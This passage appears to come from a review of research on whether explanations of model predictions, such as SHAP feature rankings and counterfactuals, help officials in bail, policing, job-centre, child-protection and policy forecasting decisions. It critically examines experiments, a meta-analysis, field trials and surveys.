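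Ibrahim and colleagues measured reliance by how far the model moved each participant's estimate. If unaided people put a defendant's risk at 0.4 on average, the model predicts 0.8 and a participant estimates 0.6, the model's influence is one half. Every group gave more weight to the model when it had been more accurate in their cases, including the group that saw only the score, so participants did not need an explanation to do this. No group gave the model less weight when it had been less fair, which the researchers measured by comparing how often it wrongly rated black and white defendants as high risk.

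Participants who saw the full SHAP lists could recognise an unfair model, and those who saw diverse counterfactuals could recognise an inaccurate one, but neither group could do both. The evidence for these two results is also weak. The researchers ran four tests on each of five groups: whether participants could judge their own performance, the model's accuracy and its fairness, and whether they adjusted to its fairness. At the 5% level, about one of these twenty tests would come out significant by chance.

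When the model was wrong, people who saw diverse counterfactuals also did significantly better than people who saw only the score. Their overall accuracy was no higher, so they presumably did worse when the model was right, by about enough to offset the gain. A court that worries mainly about bad predictions might accept that tradeoff.

The results on race are harder to interpret. In every group, participants lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points when the score had no explanation and larger with every explanation, up to 0.59 points with diverse counterfactuals. Participants tried to correct for bias without knowing how much there was. One wrote that they had assumed the algorithm would be racially biased and had lowered its scores for African Americans. But no explanation significantly reduced the gap between black and white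 defendants in participants' own false alarms.

Most groups rated the explanations as moderately useful, but people who found them more useful did not make better predictions. Participants' comments show that the SHAP lists and counterfactuals served different purposes. One participant kept forgetting to consider age until they saw it in the SHAP list. Another ignored the counterfactuals because they showed how the algorithm could have reached a different decision, but not why it reached the one it did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of explanation but did not test the combination.

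### Do people read the explanations?

All these experiments assume that participants read what is on the screen. Spillner and colleagues tested this assumption by hiding an instruction in one of the AI's explanations. It told participants to choose the wrong answer for that student, so their answer would show whether they had read it. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

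The results did not support the researchers' initial suspicion that these participants were clicking at random. Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards, about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory test. Those who took less than two seconds over the final decision were no less accurate than those who took longer. They seem to have taken the task seriously and found the explanation unnecessary.

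The hidden test was also easy to miss because it came with the easiest case in the set, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. The 87% therefore describes people whose opinion the AI had just confirmed, and more of them would probably have read the text if the AI had contradicted them.

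This is still a problem for human oversight, because a plausible prediction can rest on an outdated record or a feature the agency should not use. A counsellor who agrees with the prediction has little reason to look at the list, so she will miss the error the list was supposed to reveal.

The form of the explanation affected reading time and persuasion. The study compared three ways of showing how much each feature had mattered (coloured highlights in the table of student data, a bar chart and a written description) with no explanation. People took about twice as long with highlights as with no explanation, three times as long with the chart and four times as long with the text. The chart and the text also made them more likely to change their minds, but the highlights had no significant effect.

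More time and more persuasion did not help participants judge when the AI was right. Among those who saw the written description, participants with no experience of AI switched to its answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Those with experience were more selective, switching 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. But experienced participants who saw the bar chart switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

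These comparisons are exploratory, and some of the differences between formats could come from a change of model. The researchers tested the chart and text versions in a second round, using a real model and SHAP values. In the first round, they had fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and worked out matching explanations afterwards. The AI was right about 73% of the time in both rounds, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all its suggestions.

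### Trust in a system that people consider unfair

Officials also accept or reject forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Police forces in several countries use models that predict where crime will happen, and critics object that these models learn from records of where the police looked for crime in the past. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested whether explanations lead to appropriate trust in such a system among 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people.

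In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a place to patrol. They then saw the AI's choice and made a final decision. Depending on their group, participants got no explanation of the AI's choice, a written one, a visual one or a mixture of the two. The explanations contained far more than a feature ranking normally does. They listed the main factors and their percentage weights, the AI's confidence, its sources of uncertainty, a similar past case and the weather.

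The researchers set the AI to be right in four of the eight rounds and wrong in the other four. Appropriate trust meant following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Among lay people, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to this measure or to the study's other measures of appropriate trust. On average, lay people chose the correct place in three rounds and the officers in four. Always following the AI would also have given four correct choices.

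The explanations affected people's opinions more than their decisions. Lay people found the visual and mixed versions more useful than no explanation, but they did not trust the AI more. Officers who saw the mixed version reported higher trust, about 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other groups. Each group had only about three officers, so the difference may easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, the mixed version raised officers' trust without improving their decisions.

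One officer wrote that using AI for predictive policing was fundamentally wrong because nobody could train a system to do police work. Before the experiment, that officer had rated their trust in such systems at 2 out of 10, while the officers' average was 7.2, so most of them had no strong objection. The officer was also in the group that saw no explanation. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that explanations failed to produce appropriate trust, but very little about whether they can persuade people who think a system is unfair.

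A feature ranking seems unlikely to overcome distrust that comes from concerns about bias. An officer who thinks the crime records are biased will not change her mind on learning that historical crime data contributed most to the forecast, and may even become more suspicious. To answer her objection, the agency would need evidence about how it collected the records and how the model's errors are distributed between neighbourhoods. The bail experiment supports this doubt, since participants who distrusted the algorithm on race corrected its scores at least as much with explanations as without them. If the system is biased, this distrust is warranted, and an explanation that removed it would do harm.

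### The pooled evidence

The results of any single experiment depend partly on its task, model and participants. Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, published in the *Journal of Decision Systems*. All 33 studies had people choose from a fixed set of answers and compared separate groups of participants.

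Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by how much accuracy varies from person to person. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations were more accurate than unaided people by 0.52 (about 4,600 participants). They were more accurate than people who had the predictions without explanations by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; about 7,700 participants).

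In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. On that scale, people given AI with explanations are almost six points more accurate than people given no help, and about one of those points comes from the explanations.

Haag also compared three kinds of explanation, again measured against predictions alone.

| Explanation | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
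|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions or importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the result for features differs significantly from zero, but the three results do not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so they do not show that rankings are the best choice. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are also wide enough to include larger benefits than the one for features. Haag argues that the match between the explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. For instance, counterfactuals may suit someone exploring a problem better than someone who has to classify cases quickly.

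Haag's average also excludes tasks with a numerical answer, such as forecasting an inflation rate, and experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, such as those with the fraud analysts. The comparison group sometimes saw the AI's confidence as well as its prediction, which may have made the added benefit of explanations look smaller.

Gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, which is another reason for caution. Haag checked each study for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded after the experiment began, and no analysis plan written in advance. The gain over predictions alone was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk, and the differences between these groups were significant. The gain in the low-risk studies, 17 of the 33, was indistinguishable from zero. Without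 the four high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls from 0.09 to 0.07, and its confidence interval becomes −0.01 to 0.15.

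## Field studies with unemployment counsellors and child-protection workers

In the experiments above, a wrong answer harmed nobody. Two field trials tracked officials working on real cases and what later happened to the people they assessed. In the first, some counsellors at six job centres saw a feature ranking next to the risk score. In the second, child-protection workers saw a score without any reasons for it.

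### The job-centre experiment

The researchers assigned whole job centres to the two groups because technical limits prevented them from assigning individual counsellors. All the counsellors attended an information session about the new system and agreed to take part. The agency's rules required them to look at an older model's assessment as well as the new system's.

Wan and colleagues collected the outcomes in December 2021, well over a year after the last people had registered. They counted a high label as a prediction of long-term unemployment, and a medium or low label as a prediction against it. A counsellor who changed a high label to medium was right if the person did not stay unemployed for a year. Changing medium to low did not affect her accuracy. The published accuracy results cover the 5,728 cases that the model labelled high, where a counsellor could only keep the label or lower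 it.

### Inferring what counsellors believed

Wan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a list contradicts something a counsellor believes. They did not ask counsellors for their beliefs, but inferred them from the decisions of the 77 who saw no list. For this they used LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps the features that best predict an outcome and drops the rest. One regression looked for features that went with the model's high labels. Another looked for features that went with counsellors raising, keeping or lowering a label. Each kept nine features, including these:

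| Feature | Model's labels | Counsellors' changes |
|---|---|---|
| College education | Higher risk | Lowered the label |
| Social integration subsidy | Higher risk | – |
| Age over 56 | Higher risk | – |
| Personal employment plan | – | Lowered the label |
| Nationality from outside the European Economic Area | – | Raised the label |

College education was the only feature that the model and the counsellors clearly weighted in opposite directions. It was only weakly linked to the model's high labels (a coefficient of 0.127, compared with 1.163 for the subsidy), but it predicted counsellors' changes better than any other feature.

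A counsellor can override a label without disagreeing with how the model treats a particular feature. Wan and colleagues (2022) list the subsidy among the features that led counsellors to lower labels. Yet in their final labels, counsellors still rated people who received the subsidy as higher risk, as the model did. Counsellors may have agreed with the direction of this association but thought the model exaggerated its size. The same could be true of college education.

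Counsellors also met most jobseekers in person. If graduates tended to make a good impression, counsellors may have lowered the graduates' labels for that reason, whatever they believed about degrees. The regression pools all 77 counsellors, so it cannot show which of them held the belief.

### When the list included college education

Among jobseekers with the same risk score who registered in the same quarter, counsellors who saw a list of features without college education were right 3.5 percentage points less often than counsellors who saw no list. When the list included college education, the gap was 10.4 points larger, at 13.9 points. Wan and colleagues worked out which features the counsellors without lists would have seen, so both comparisons are between similar jobseekers.

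A second regression separates the high labels that counsellors kept from those they lowered. Adding up its coefficients gives the difference between counsellors with and without the list in each situation.

| Counsellor's decision | College education on the list | Difference in accuracy | Difference in confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high label | No | −2.4 points | −0.01 |
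| Kept the high label | Yes | −7.3 points | +0.17 |
| Lowered the label | No | +2.3 points | +0.10 |
| Lowered the label | Yes | −19.2 points | −0.06 |

Accuracy fell by far the most for labels that counsellors lowered when the list included college education. This breakdown is less reliable than the overall result because the list may have changed which labels counsellors lowered. The jobseekers whose labels were lowered could therefore differ between the two groups.

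Wan and colleagues think the list drew counsellors' attention to the feature they disagreed with and away from others that mattered. For example, a 58-year-old graduate who has been out of work for months may be labelled high-risk. A counsellor who sees "college education" among the reasons may reject the label because that reason looks wrong, and give too little thought to the graduate's age. The researchers did not measure attention, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

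They also point out that conflict can improve decisions when officials have information the model lacks, and that an agency cannot tell in advance which effect it will get. Counsellors in their study may have had such information. Among those who didn't see the list, lowered labels were correct about 27 percentage points more often when college education was among the model's top six features than when it wasn't. Labels they kept were about equally accurate in both situations. So counsellors seem to have been fairly good at spotting graduates whom the model had wrongly rated as high risk. Among counsellors who saw the list, the advantage was only about five points, so the list may have interfered with a judgement that counsellors otherwise made comparatively well.

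### Confidence when the list matched their views

In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the list agrees with the counsellor. They identified seven features that best predicted counsellors' final labels, including age, the subsidy and previous long-term unemployment. They then compared cases in which at least four of the six SHAP features were among these seven with cases in which none were. The average confidence ratings come from their regression.

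| | No matching features | Four or more matching features |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors without the list | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Counsellors with the list | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Without the list, confidence was 0.14 points lower in the matching cases, but with the list it was 0.14 points higher. The researchers interpret the 0.28-point gap between these differences as confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already thinks.

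The table suggests a slightly different description, in which most of the effect came from lists that lowered counsellors' confidence. Lists that matched none of their views lowered it by 0.25 points, while lists that matched their views raised it by only 0.03. The effect was also much smaller in less extreme comparisons, falling to 0.08 when the comparison group included cases with one matching feature and to 0.03 when it included cases with two.

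Uneven confidence could still do harm. Wan and colleagues imagine a counsellor who has to divide scarce help between two people with the same predicted risk. If the list for one person fits her ideas and the list for the other doesn't, she may favour the first. The 2022 paper did not examine whether the more confident decisions were more accurate. In the later analysis, counsellors who kept a high label when the list included college education were more confident than those without a list, but no more accurate and possibly less accurate.

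### Only six job centres

The trial covered thousands of jobseekers, but the researchers randomised only six job centres. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if the list had no effect, the most extreme of the 20 possible results would occur one time in 20. A test that compares centres therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05, or 0.10 if it allows for effects in either direction.

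The papers report much smaller p-values because their tests treat each registration as the unit of analysis. The randomisation test in the 2022 paper drew at random from the observations rather than reassigning whole job centres. The 2024 paper gives standard errors of 1.5 points for the 3.5-point gap and 3.0 points for the additional 10.4 points, and does not mention adjusting them for job centres.

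Suppose the 5,728 cases were spread evenly over the six centres, and differences between centres accounted for just 1% of the variation in accuracy. Such an adjustment would then more than triple the standard error of the 3.5-point gap, to about 4.9 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

The 10.4-point result is more reliable. It measures how the gap between the two groups changes when college education is added to the list, so a centre that is less accurate overall does not distort it. But with only three centres in each group, much of the difference might come from one centre where graduates find work unusually easily or slowly.

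Wan and colleagues reply that differences between centres are unlikely to explain their confidence result, because the effect grew as the contrast in matching features grew. This argument has some force, since centres would have to differ in a very particular way to produce that pattern. However, all three comparisons use the same cases with four or more matching features, and the comparison groups overlap, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. The counsellors in the two groups were similar in age, education, sex and years of service, but differed in how many jobseekers they saw each month.

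The accuracy result also depends on a single conflicting feature, college education. The researchers chose it based on counsellors' overrides, not outcomes, so the choice itself did not create the harm. But they cannot separate the effect of conflict from other effects specific to college education. The trial also continued into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when records of past jobseekers may have been less useful than usual for forecasting.

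Counsellors got no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn whether they or the model had been right about graduates. Wan and colleagues suggest giving them this feedback and explaining why the model links college education with higher risk. Feedback might have reduced the harm over time.

Neither paper gives the list's effect across all decisions, including those about jobseekers labelled low or medium risk. The 2022 paper cites a conference paper by Zejnilović and colleagues, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (2021), for details of the experiment. The two later papers support the narrower conclusion that the list probably made counsellors less accurate about high-risk jobseekers when it conflicted with their views on education.

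### A longer list in Sweden

Swedish caseworkers see ten factors instead of six, but some still cannot work out the reasons for a recommendation. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* quotes one caseworker as saying that, after a refusal, "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale".

Part of the problem is that the agency uses LIME to rank factors by their effect on a person's estimated chance of finding work, while the recommendation depends on both that chance and how long the person has been unemployed. Suppose a 50-year-old has been out of work for two weeks and has an estimated chance of 40%. The system rates him as too close to the job market to need the programme. His age may appear among the main factors because it lowered his chance considerably, even though a lower chance makes him more likely to get a place. Anyone who read the list as the reasons for the recommendation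 would wrongly conclude that the agency had turned him down partly because of his age.

In its letters to jobseekers, the agency always lists length of unemployment first, even though this factor makes less and less difference the longer someone has been out of work. A caseworker or jobseeker can therefore read the list carefully and still misunderstand the decision.

### What child-protection screeners wanted to know

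Child-protection agencies in the United States receive more than four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, and screeners decide which families an investigator should visit. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors who do this job in a Colorado county. The county was introducing a model that gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove them from home within two years.

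The researchers first watched the screeners work without the model. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each report and decided after a minute or two of discussion. They spent much of the time weighing "risk factors", such as a very young child, against "protective factors", such as a trusted adult in the child's life. A list of SHAP values offers something similar, which helps explain why the format appealed to them.

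Three teams then practised with real past reports and the model's scores. They often ignored a score when it conflicted with their own judgement. In one case, a team went back to the family's history because the score was high. Another team said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly, and wished they knew "how we got to the score".

In interviews afterwards, the screeners were confident that they wanted to know the reasons for a prediction, and thought it would help to see how important each factor was. They were also interested in which changes would reduce a child's risk, which the model cannot show because it does not capture causes. Some wanted to see similar past cases, while others thought these would take too long to read. The researchers had suggested several of these options, including the importance of each factor, so the answers don't show what screeners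 would have asked for unprompted.

Zytek and colleagues designed five screens around these requests.

| Screen | What it shows | Screeners' first reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Case details | SHAP contributions for one child, as risk and protective factors | Most interested in this one |
| Sandbox | The new score if the user changes some factors | Users might take it as advice on what to change |
| Similar cases | Histories of children with similar records | Could lead to biased decisions |
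| Global importance | A permutation ranking for the whole model | Better suited to training |
| Factor distributions | Typical factor values for each score, and how many of those children the authorities removed | Too much to read during a decision |

The tests that followed left out similar cases. In these tests, 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists each worked through up to seven reports. The screeners rated the case details as helpful in 91.8% of 73 analyses, the factor distributions in 20.5% and the sandbox in 16.4%. No one named the global ranking as helpful, which fits its purpose, since an average over all children is of little use to a screener reviewing one child. Case details was also the default screen, which probably raised its rating.

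Screeners found parts of the list confusing. The model had one feature for a child's age and others for each age group, so the same fact could appear several times with different contributions. The list also implied that missing birth dates for two parents were protective, which one screener could not believe. The researchers showed ten factors by default instead of over 400, merged overlapping ones, and replaced "true" and "false" with plain statements such as "child does not have siblings".

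The screeners also explained what had made them trust the model more or less. Of the 41 answers about greater trust, 13 said the score or the explanation agreed with the screener's own intuition, and another eight mentioned particular factors on the list. Agreement is a weak reason for trust, because a screener whose intuition is wrong will be just as reassured when the model makes the same mistake. The researchers saw no sign that screeners used the explanations to correct errors in the model's reasoning. Screeners tended to disregard scores they thought were wrong.

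The 91.8% measures what screeners liked, and nobody knows whether their decisions improved. Zytek and colleagues had no true outcomes to compare the decisions with because, to protect families' privacy, they had combined real descriptions of suspected abuse with artificial data for the other factors.

### A trial with a score and no reasons

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) measured what happened to the children. Their trial ran in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The model came from the same group of developers and predicted the same outcome on the same scale. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports, and about 170 workers took part, in teams of around five.

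The researchers randomised households. Workers could look up the score for a family in the score group each time somebody reported that family during the trial. For the other families, the same screen showed no score. Workers dealt with families in both groups, so differences in their skill cannot explain the results. They did not have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

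For each child, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 and, in a corner, the probability of removal from home. A score of 15 meant a 14% probability, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Workers knew what kinds of information the model used, but got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. The trial therefore compared showing a score without a feature ranking to showing no score at all.

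To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They chose six kinds of hospital visit often associated with abuse or neglect and combined them into an equally weighted index.

| Outcome | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
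| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but none of the changes is significant at the 5% level on its own. The index that combines them is barely significant. The researchers had named the six outcomes in advance but had not said how they would combine them. When they simply counted the visits that fell into any of the six categories, the p-value was 0.100. The share of children with extremely high harm also fell by 60%, from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned that test. The trial gives reasonable evidence of a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

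The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and did not investigate children with high scores more often when they had it. The improvement therefore did not come from following the score, and the teams seem to have chosen better on other grounds. Children they decided not to investigate later suffered slightly less harm than uninvestigated children in households without a score. Among the children they did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%.

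The teams' notes give some evidence of how this happened. When the score was available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to write about siblings or custody, and the increase was about the same for words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills think that the score summed up the family's history and freed the teams to consider how the latest allegation fitted into it. The model could not do this because it did not use the latest allegation. The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those with notes containing question marks or words like "unclear".

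Some of the benefit might have come from reminding workers to think about family history, regardless of the score. Workers looked up every report in both groups, so opening the tool cannot explain the difference between them. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children in the score group, and their outcomes resembled those of children without a score. Even so, the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number would have had some effect. Showing some workers random scores as a placebo would settle the question, but no child-protection agency could responsibly do that.

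The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, the investigation rate for Black children with below-average risk was about 60 percentage points higher than for other children at similar risk. With the score, the two rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the model, harm was statistically indistinguishable from harm when the teams decided with the score. This gives no reason to let the model decide alone, but it doesn't prove that the teams did better. Fairness is a stronger reason to keep the teams, because choosing by score alone would have sent investigators to many more Hispanic and low-income families.

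### What officials asked for and what helped

The child-protection screeners in the Sibyl study wanted to see how each factor contributed to a score. Teams doing the same job apparently protected children better when they had a score, even though it didn't show these contributions. Job-centre counsellors who were given a list of contributions made, if anything, worse decisions about high-risk jobseekers than with the score alone.

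The screeners may still have been right to ask. No group in the child-protection trial saw a score with reasons, so a ranking might have added to the benefit, reduced it or made no difference. The two trials also differ in ways that could matter more than the ranking. Child-protection teams discussed each case, while counsellors decided alone. The child-protection trial compared teams that had a score with teams that didn't, whereas both groups of counsellors had one.

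The screeners' request may also have been partly about what the score meant. The team that wished it knew how the model had reached a score had just said that it did not understand the score's meaning. Before the trial, the workers practised on examples. In one, a child had no history of reports, but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate whatever the score. In another, a child had a long history and a high score, but the latest report did not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them.

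These examples showed the workers what the model left out and therefore what they had to judge for themselves. Grimon and Mills think this clear division helped the teams use the score well. Counsellors could not tell from the six features on the job-centre list where their own knowledge would add most. An agency can describe what its model does and doesn't use without calculating SHAP values.

A trial could directly test whether reasons help by giving some teams the score alone and others the score with a list of reasons, but it would have to be large. Grimon and Mills had about an 85% chance of detecting an effect on the harm index as big as the one they found, using a 10% significance level. If adding the list produced a further benefit half that size, researchers would need about four times as many children, or almost 19,000, to have the same chance of detecting it.

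## What policymakers need from a forecast

The child-protection trial could draw on thousands of children because teams assess new reports every day. Policymakers decide much less often. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, for example, sets interest rates eight times a year. To detect a five-point improvement in accuracy, a trial needs about 1,250 decisions in each half, and the committee would take more than 150 years to make enough for one half.

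Researchers would also struggle to say which decisions were correct. A counsellor's label can be checked after a year, but inflation after a rate rise also depends on energy prices, wages and the exchange rate, and nobody can observe what it would have been without the rise. Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. If a health ministry closes schools because a model predicts full hospitals, and the hospitals stay half empty, the forecast may have been wrong or the closures may have worked. Even if people knew which it was, they could still disagree about the decision because they weigh children's education against infections differently.

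Policy decisions also pass through many people. Analysts run the models, managers combine the results with other evidence, and a committee or minister decides. A feature ranking could improve the decision even if the minister never sees it, for instance by helping an analyst notice a faulty input and drop the model. Researchers also could not test a ranking's effect by showing it to only half of a committee, because the members talk to each other.

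None of the work on epidemics, migration and inflation described below includes a controlled test of whether feature rankings improve senior policymakers' decisions. The closest evidence comes from the ten higher-education decision-makers in Budapest who answered questions about SHAP plots, and from the crowd workers who chose between two models of Airbnb prices. The evidence on policymakers comes from surveys, interviews, focus groups and developers' accounts, which show what people want and use but not whether their decisions improve.

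### What users of epidemic forecasts wanted

The broadest of these studies, *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026), covers COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 143 people between September 2024 and March 2025 and interviewed 13, of whom 11 had dealt with epidemic forecasts. Of those surveyed, 105 people across 46 countries reported taking part in COVID-19 policy discussions at national, regional or field level. Most supplied evidence to politicians. The researchers note that politicians themselves are hard to study because there are few of them, they have little time, and their staff shield them.

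Respondents most often picked the projected impact of interventions (65%), the epidemic's peak (64%) and prevalence, the share of people infected at a given time (62%). Christen and colleagues describe these answers in one place as the information people received and in another as the information they valued, so the percentages may partly reflect what modellers chose to send.

Answers varied with national income.

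| Countries | Top measure | Top reason for confidence | Top barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Epidemic peak and reproduction number (81% each) | Knowing the modellers' earlier work (76%) | Forecasts not relevant to the context (30%) |
| Upper-middle income | Epidemic peak and uncertainty bounds (92% each) | Direct contact with the modellers (92%) | Late delivery (36%) |
| Lower-middle income | Prevalence (70%) | Knowing the modellers' earlier work (63%) | Too many limitations (28%) |
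| Low income | Projected impact of interventions (76%) | Knowing the modellers' earlier work (62%) | Colleagues did not understand the method or the forecasts (32% each) |

The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. Only 12 to 35 people in each income group answered the question about confidence. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and at a modelling conference, so the sample probably overrepresents people who are comfortable with models.

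In the two poorer groups of countries, 17 of 69 respondents said they did not understand the modelling method themselves, compared with 1 of 47 in the two richer groups. Showing uncertainty explicitly made 72% of respondents in high-income countries more confident, but only 23% in low-income countries. Interviewees in poorer countries put more weight on who had made the forecast and whether an expert could explain it.

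Forecasts were most useful when they settled a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to order more tests or approve a vaccine purchase. A health official in Iceland said decision-makers wanted to know whether the next wave would be about the same, twice as bad or half as bad. Icelandic officials used a university team's curves of expected hospital admissions to justify rapidly expanding intensive care. In Malawi, forecasts for individual townships guided the location of treatment centres, and in Madagascar officials used daily forecasts to deploy ambulances. In each case, officials needed to know how many patients to expect, where and when.

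Interviewees in Sweden, Zimbabwe, Laos and the United Kingdom also described comparing scenarios, such as an epidemic with and without school closures. Respondents preferred graphs and short policy briefs, and received more scientific papers than they wanted. Dashboards were common but less popular, because using one takes time and some skill.

Many of the obstacles were unrelated to explanation. Data arrived late or not at all, and forecasts came after decisions had been made. Some officials in poorer countries resisted models from abroad because the developers hadn't consulted anyone who knew the local data.

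A ranking of a model's inputs is not among the leading answers in any income group. The nearest item is transparent assumptions, which gave confidence to 68% of respondents in high-income countries and 38% in low-income ones. The others would not necessarily reject a ranking. Respondents may never have seen one, because many epidemic models simulate how infections spread from stated assumptions instead of learning from a table of features. But people who lack timely data and can't reach the modellers are unlikely to make a SHAP chart their first priority.

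Contact between modellers and officials was poor before the COVID-19 pandemic. In a 2015 survey of 39 American public health practitioners, about one in five communicated directly with people who build models (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018, *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling*). *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the networks linking scientists to policymakers during the pandemic were improvised.

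### Redesigning a dashboard with its users

The Scenario Modeling Hub, an American project, publishes projections of infectious diseases under different assumptions, for example about vaccination. Its earlier designers had not worked systematically with users. *Design as an Ingredient* (Chen, Dave and colleagues, 2026), a preprint under peer review, describes a redesign based on three rounds of online focus groups with public health officials between January and July 2025.

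The 19 officials in the first round discussed what they would use projections for. They wanted to know where the data came from and how the models worked, and they wanted projections for their own area that they could act on. In the second round, 16 officials commented on existing charts and new sketches. They preferred simple displays with context, including epidemic curves, case counts, comparisons between interventions and preselected findings. Nine officials tried rough prototypes in the third round. They liked being able to compare several scenarios, and they wanted the main conclusions on the dashboard itself and optional learning material instead of the compulsory introduction.

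These officials wanted an explanation of the data and method behind the whole projection. A list of the features that raised this week's number would give them only a small part of that. The focus groups also recorded preferences, as the child-protection screeners' ratings did. Nobody has shown that officials plan better with the new dashboard than with the old one, and a compulsory introduction might improve understanding even if users dislike it.

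### Ranges, thresholds and the cost of being wrong

Migration officials often ask for a single number. In its guidance on migration forecasts, the OECD advises modellers to give them a range or a set of scenarios instead, because wars, economic shocks and policy changes make a single number misleading. One set it cites has four scenarios, based on whether countries' economies converge or diverge and whether governments cooperate or act alone.

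The guidance also recommends quantiles. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a 95% quantile of 90,000 arrivals for a given year means there is a 1-in-20 chance of more than 90,000 arrivals that year. Modellers can also give the probability of crossing a threshold that matters to the agency, and show the range in a fan chart, where the bands widen further into the future.

Suppose a country has places for 60,000 asylum seekers. Preparing a reserve centre costs €10 million, and improvising one after a surge costs €50 million. The reserve is worth preparing if the probability of more than 60,000 arrivals is above 10/50, or 20%. Two models could both forecast 50,000 arrivals and both rank conflict in the same neighbouring country first. If the chance of exceeding 60,000 is 10% according to one model and 30% according to the other, the minister should prepare the reserve only in the second case,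 but she could not learn this from the forecast of 50,000 or the ranking.

Her decision is also hard to judge afterwards. If the probability is 30% and she prepares the reserve, it will stand empty seven times out of ten even though she decided correctly each time.

### Foresight at the Danish Refugee Council

Foresight, a system the Danish Refugee Council developed with IBM, combines a forecast with scenarios and information about possible causes. The council has used it since 2020 to predict how many people will be forcibly displaced in a country in the current year and the next three. *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) describes how it works. All three authors work for the organisations that built it.

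The developers began with a monitoring programme's interviews with thousands of people on the move. They grouped the reasons for leaving, such as conflict, economic need and lack of rights, and matched them to more than 120 national indicators. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the job-centre trial, turn these indicators into a forecast for each year. A second set of models estimates a range intended to contain half of all outcomes, but Nair and colleagues had too little data to check whether it does.

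To build a scenario, an analyst chooses a percentage change in an indicator of the economy, conflict, governance, the natural environment or population. The system multiplies this change by an elasticity, the percentage by which displacement tends to change when the indicator changes by 1%. If the forecast is one million people and the elasticity for conflict is 0.4, a 5% rise in conflict adds 2%, or 20,000 people.

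The elasticities come from a separate linear model. The developers first considered changing the inputs of the boosted trees directly, but this gave unreliable forecasts. An analyst who changes the conflict setting therefore sees an association estimated by the linear model, which may differ from how the trees used conflict in the forecast. For Myanmar, whose own data were too sparse, the system uses estimates from a group of 25 countries.

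A third component is a diagram of how displacement and social and economic conditions depend on one another. Experts proposed the links, and software estimated their strength from data. The method doesn't allow loops, so the developers removed the weakest link in each loop. But loops are common in practice, since conflict damages an economy and a damaged economy can prolong conflict.

*Scenario-based XAI for humanitarian aid forecasting*, by Andres, Wolf and colleagues, also describes interviews that the developers held with staff from 13 field offices while designing the system. Staff wanted to understand what causes displacement, worried about the quality of the data, and wanted the limits of the method stated openly. They also preferred errors expressed as percentages to more technical measures. Scenarios address the question of causes more directly than a feature ranking would, but the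 elasticities still describe associations in past data.

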